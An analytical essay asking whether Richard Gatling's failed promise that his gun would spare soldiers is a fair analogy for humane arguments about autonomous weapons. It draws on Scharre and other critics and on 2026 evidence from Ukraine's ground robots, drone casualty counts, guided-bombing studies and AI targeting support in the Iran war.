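Scharre's view has changed little since 2018, but his emphasis has shifted. When someone at the Carnegie Council asked whether there would be time to make moral choices about these weapons, he answered that slow military purchasing would provide it. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), he lists slow purchasing among the real obstacles to military AI and says that the Pentagon needs to move faster. He still wants rules, he writes, because armies need weapons that work as intended, "not because autonomy is inherently illegal or unethical". Three months earlier, on the podcast, he had still made the moral case that people should bear some responsibility for the killing. In the paper, he may have chosen the argument most likely to persuade the Pentagon.

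### Other readings of Gatling

In *War Machines*, a review of Scharre's book, the Canadian international affairs scholar Stephanie Carvin (2018) sees Gatling's letter as an early example of a "thoroughly American ambition" to replace soldiers with technology, or at least to protect them. Scharre treats Gatling's hope as a prediction that failed, while Carvin treats it as a wish that has lasted since the Civil War. She thinks AI and robotics may soon fulfil it entirely.

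The two readings are compatible, since people can keep wanting something after the first attempt fails. "American" is less convincing as a description of Gatling, who was offering his gun to France by 1863. Carvin notes that this time countries such as Russia and China are believed to be developing autonomous weapons too. She praises Scharre for recognising that states may build them largely because they fear that others will. The same fear would have kept either general in the two-army example from sending his men home.

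In dynomight's post, Gatling's letter is the first in a series of stories about inventors, including Alfred Nobel, Mikhail Kalashnikov and Leo Szilárd. The post does not mention AI, but one reader commented, "I feel like this is about AI." The stories are less alike than the title suggests. Nobel hoped for a weapon so terrible that wars would become impossible, which is the deterrence argument. Szilárd pressed for research on the atomic bomb because he feared what Hitler might do with one, and in July 1945 he petitioned the American government not to use it on Japan under the conditions of the time. Keller's comparison is therefore also loose, because Szilárd worried about an enemy getting the weapon first, whereas Gatling did not consider in his letter what would happen if the enemy had his gun.

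*Ghost in the Machine* (2025) warns that governments may use unmanned weapons to justify cutting troop numbers too far, plan unrealistically in peacetime, and discover the real consequences only when war comes. This is nearly the reverse of what happened to Gatling's plan, because the armies that bought rapid-fire guns at least kept their men.

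## Whether the comparison with autonomous weapons is fair

Gatling's failure counts heavily against the humane argument for autonomous weapons that concerns soldiers, but hardly at all against the one that concerns civilians. Scharre's use of the comparison roughly matches this, since he brings up Gatling when he argues about soldiers but not when he argues about civilians.

### Replacing soldiers

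The comparison fits the substitution argument best. Autonomous weapons, like the Gatling gun, let one person deliver far more force. Rival armies can adopt both, and the makers of both profit from the hope that their weapons will save lives. Makers are also still tempted to oversell. Katola (2026) reports in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* that the manufacturer Tencore called the 17-hour journey the world's first such operation. Three weeks earlier, the company had said only that its first combat mission was "maybe" the world's first.

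Gatling's crew stood beside the gun, where the enemy could shoot at them, so the gun could protect soldiers only if the army sent fewer of them. An operator can control a robot from kilometres away, so an army could keep all its soldiers and still expose fewer of them to danger. Army size alone therefore can't show whether robots protect soldiers, although it nearly could for Gatling's gun.

The war in Ukraine offers the best test so far. According to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026), Ukrainian ground robots carried out 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August. Many of these trips would otherwise have put drivers or stretcher-bearers within reach of Russian drones. But the number of missions overstates the number of people spared, because commanders may send robots on trips they would never have risked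 a soldier on.

Ukraine's Third Army Corps hopes to replace about a third of its frontline troops with robots by the end of 2026, according to *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The corps's commander, Andrii Biletskyi, says infantry now does only a tenth of what it did before drones became a constant threat. But the robots struggle with obstacles and cannot clear a trench or a building as infantry can.

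Even so, neither side has found that it needs fewer soldiers. In September 2026 Vladimir Putin raised the authorised number of Russian service members to 1,550,500. Meduza's *Putin orders fourth expansion of Russia's armed forces this year* (2026) notes that he had raised the military's authorised strength only three times in the first four years of the invasion. Authorised posts can stay empty, so the number of troops in the field is a better measure. bigmir)net's *Сирський назвав кількість окупантів в Україні* (2026) cites Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, for a figure of 721,300 Russian troops in Ukraine. Xinhua's *Putin ups Russia's military personnel to nearly 2.4 mln* (2026) reports that Putin has spoken of more than 700,000. According to bigmir)net, Russia's losses exceeded its recruitment by a few thousand in the first half of the year, so if its force shrinks, casualties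 may be the reason.

Ukraine turned to robots partly because it is short of soldiers. Syrskyi says Russia has nearly twice as many troops (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Syrsky Says Russia's 2026 Offensive Failed Despite Nearly 2-to-1 Troop Advantage*). The armies of 1918 shrank their divisions for a similar reason.

In The National's *Ukraine front line reduced to robotic kill zone* (2026), though, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, who commanded Ukraine's forces before Syrskyi, says that very few people can now operate in the combat zone and that robots are tending to replace them. Drones are a large part of the danger there, so robots are partly solving a problem that other unmanned weapons created.

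Those weapons kill and wound large numbers of people. Rushton (2026) reports in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* that Ukraine's General Staff counted 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or irrecoverably wounded in September 2026, 32,739 of them (about 71 per cent) by drones. The Defence Ministry says it has video of every drone casualty it counts. But Ukrainian units earn points for verified hits and exchange the points for equipment, so they have a reason to claim as many hits as they can. Rushton adds that drones cause the vast majority of casualties on both sides.

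Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, attributes a higher figure to Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister. That figure is a share of strikes rather than casualties, and a strike may hit nobody, for example if it hits an empty vehicle.

The casualties may also be more likely to die. Commanders quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Soldiers Are Increasingly Dying Instead of Being Wounded* say that up to 70 per cent of Russian casualties are now killed rather than wounded. The totals for the First World War imply a share of about 27 per cent. The Ukrainian figure is an upper limit from one side in the war, so the real difference may be much smaller.

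Robots may still save Ukrainian lives. InternetUA's *50 тисяч місій за пів року* (2026) quotes a 23-year-old deputy commander, a former infantryman, who thinks many of his dead friends might be alive if the army had used robots widely sooner. He may well be right. Gatling's argument also concerned only the soldiers on the side with the gun, and by that standard Ukraine's robots are doing better than his gun did.

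In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Axe (2026) describes an assault that Russian drones defeated. In a battle like this, the attacker loses machines instead of men, as supporters of substitution hope. Russia uses ground robots too. In *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, Vivdych (2026) points out that the General Staff's own total since 2022 is only 3,213, so at least one of the two counts is unreliable. Ukraine also says that these losses have forced Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs. If so, the robots had been replacing soldiers, but only until they were destroyed.

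### Which of these weapons are autonomous

Humans pilot most of these machines. The Reuters reporters watched the Third Army Corps's operators fire a robot's machine gun with handheld controllers. Some newer robots drive themselves, but driving is a different task from choosing whom to attack. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) describes how soldiers mapped a route and a robot then followed it for almost 20 kilometres while its crew watched for mines and Russian drones.

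The hardest case to classify is a Russian drone that killed three civilians near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that the drone crashed into a wall and its debris killed them. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation, which found that operators had directed the drone towards a specific place. Ukrainian investigators believe, however, that its software chose the final target.

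Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, doubts that this drone was fully autonomous. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he says it was built to recognise propane tanks, and that people had decided to attack such tanks and chosen which station to send it to. He compares it to the Harpy. But the Russian operators apparently had a particular station in mind, so in that respect the drone was closer to a HARM missile, which a pilot fires at a known radar.

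| Machine | Who or what steers it | Who or what chooses the target | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack drone | A pilot | The pilot | No |
| Drone that chases a marked target | A pilot, then software | The pilot | No |
| Third Army Corps's armed ground robot | An operator | The operator | No |
| Self-driving ground robot | Software | Software only drives | No |
| Russian drone at Zaporizhzhia | Software | People chose the station, software the final target | Disputed |

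Ukraine is therefore mainly a test of remote control. Autonomous weapons could replace the pilots too, which would strengthen the substitution argument in theory. Armies could then keep fewer operators or launch more drones, the choice Scharre describes. But Zinkevych, a Ukrainian ground-robot commander, told RBC-Ukraine that a human must always make the final decision, and asked how anyone could be sure that AI would distinguish friend from foe.

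### Sparing civilians

The precision argument has little to do with Gatling. He recommended his gun for its accuracy, but he never claimed that it chose targets better than a soldier would, since the gunner chose them. Guided munitions, the bombs and missiles that steer themselves to a target, are a much closer precedent, and they have largely proved as accurate as their makers promised.

It is less clear whether guided weapons reduced civilian deaths. Carl Conetta's *Operation Enduring Freedom* (2002) found that a campaign with a larger share of guided weapons could kill more civilians per weapon. In the 1999 war over Kosovo, NATO used about 23,000 bombs and missiles, roughly a third of them guided, and killed about 500 civilians, or about 22 per thousand weapons. In the first months of the war in Afghanistan, the United States used about 12,000, more than half of them guided, and by his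 estimate killed 1,000 to 1,300 civilians, or at least 83 per thousand weapons.

Conetta's comparison suggests that accuracy can matter less than what an air force decides to bomb and how good its information is. It doesn't show that guidance made bombing more dangerous, because he had to rely heavily on press reports and the two campaigns had different targets.

The 2017 battle for Raqqa, Syria, supports the same conclusion. An American general had called the campaign against Islamic State the most precise in history, yet Amnesty International and the monitoring group Airwars concluded in 2019 that the US-led coalition had killed more than 1,600 civilians in the city. American forces also fired tens of thousands of artillery shells into Raqqa, which caused some of those deaths.

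Supporters of autonomous weapons can use this evidence too. If bad choices of target now cause many of the deaths, a weapon that chose better would prevent deaths that guided bombs could not, as Arkin hopes. Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, gives a more guarded defence. She says that autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war better than people do, and that some are already highly reliable at narrow tasks. But she worries that armies are not investing enough in the controls and testing needed for compliance. She also argues that people planned some of the most shocking AI-assisted harm to civilians in current wars, and that the AI did exactly what they asked. If she is right, keeping a person in control is not enough to protect civilians.

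Others put more weight on the weaknesses of software. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, quotes a Pentagon official who said of robots in 2005, "They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders." But the entry also lists hacking, bias and software faults among the reasons for doubt. Unlike one soldier's misjudgment, a fault in shared software could cause the same mistake in every weapon that runs it.

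### More accurate strikes, and more of them

A more precise weapon can still lead to more civilian deaths if the army using it carries out many more strikes. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes that kill two civilians each, for a total of 200 deaths. If a better weapon halves the deaths per strike but the army carries out 300 strikes, the total rises to 300. The total falls only if the army carries out fewer than 200 strikes.

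The best reason to cite Gatling in the argument about civilians is that he assumed generals would want no more fire than before, and the claim that precise weapons will spare civilians similarly depends on armies attacking about as often as before. They might attack more often, because software finds more targets or because commanders approve strikes near civilians that they would once have ruled out. But extra precise strikes could also replace artillery fire or shorten a war, and a fair count would have to include the lives saved that way.

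In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026). That is more than one every minute and a half, although many people can review targets at the same time. Maven is a targeting-support system rather than an autonomous weapon. It reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, according to *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, June 2026).

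Maven may not be the reason for the large number of strikes. In March 2003, US-led forces flew well over a thousand sorties against Iraq in a single day without it. A sortie is one flight by one aircraft, so sorties and strikes aren't directly comparable, but the figure shows that a rich air force could already attack on a huge scale.

One strike in the Iran war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports Palantir's reply that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. If outdated intelligence was the cause, a more accurate bomb would have hit the same school. We can't tell from one strike whether Maven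 raised or lowered the number of civilians killed in the whole campaign. To judge that, we would need a reliable count of the dead and an estimate of what the air forces would have bombed without Maven.

Laurent Gisel, who heads the Red Cross's legal team on warfare, thinks AI is already making war more destructive. In Gault (2026), *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, he says armies now create targets faster and more often, and attack them sooner. He adds that people tend to trust AI systems more when they are tired, stressed or in a hurry, as soldiers often are. This explains how human approval could become a formality. His account supports the idea that strikes will multiply, but he gives no figures to show by how much.

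### Starting a war

Gatling's deterrence argument has held up poorly. He told buyers that men would not fight when they had no chance of winning, but Russia has kept attacking in Ukraine while losing, by Syrskyi's estimate, about 32,000 soldiers a month. Fear of nuclear weapons has probably helped to prevent war between the great powers, but nuclear deterrence doesn't depend on one side being much stronger, as Gatling's did. It works because each side could destroy the other's cities even while losing, and nobody expects ground robots or small drones to give both sides that ability.

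Weapons that spare soldiers might make wars more likely, because a government that expects few of its own people to die has one less reason to avoid fighting. Biletskyi welcomes a similar effect on commanders. According to InternetUA, he thinks ground robots and AI will free them from constantly counting potential losses, so they can plan bolder operations. He was talking about battles within a war that Ukraine did not start, but a government considering an attack could reason the same way.

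There is some experimental evidence for this. In survey experiments reported in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found that Americans were more willing to support military action with drones than with ground troops, although the effect varied with the circumstances. But the operations were imaginary, and a government deciding on a real war also has to consider money, allies and the risk of retaliation.

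Unmanned weapons may also make a crisis easier to contain. In *Wargame of Drones*, Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran war games with national security professionals, varying whether the aircraft in the scenario had crews. Players responded with more restraint when the enemy shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft. Governments might therefore use force more readily but be slower to escalate. But both studies concern remotely piloted drones, and autonomous weapons could make escalation more likely if they reacted to each other before anyone could step in.

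### A story chosen because it failed

Scharre chose Gatling's story because it ended badly. One failed hope shows that such hopes can fail, but it is little evidence of how often they do. Someone who wanted to encourage the makers of autonomous weapons could instead cite the precise long-range weapons that may have helped to shrink armies after 1970. To estimate how often humane promises about weapons come true, one would need a list of promises compiled without regard to their outcomes. Dynomight's collection of inventors isn't such a list, since their stories are worth telling because of their irony.

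Scharre could reply that one case is enough for a warning. If a company promises that its robots are bound to save lives, Gatling's gun is a good reason to ask for evidence. It is a much weaker answer to someone who says only that the robots will probably save lives. The story is more useful for showing why Gatling was wrong, since people can check whether the same reason applies in new cases.

Some of the main objections to autonomous weapons don't depend on whether the weapons save lives. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow argued that if such a weapon committed a war crime, it might be unfair to blame anyone for it. That would remain a problem even if the weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. *Warfare* answers that the person who chose to activate the weapon is a better candidate for blame than the weapon, but concedes that blaming that person may seem unfair when the weapon does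 something unpredictable.

Not all critics want a complete ban. Sparrow finds it hard to worry much about an anti-tank mine that can tell a tank from a tractor. Gisel wants governments to prohibit some kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict others. Gault reports that American and Russian diplomats stripped a proposed United Nations treaty of its power in September 2026.
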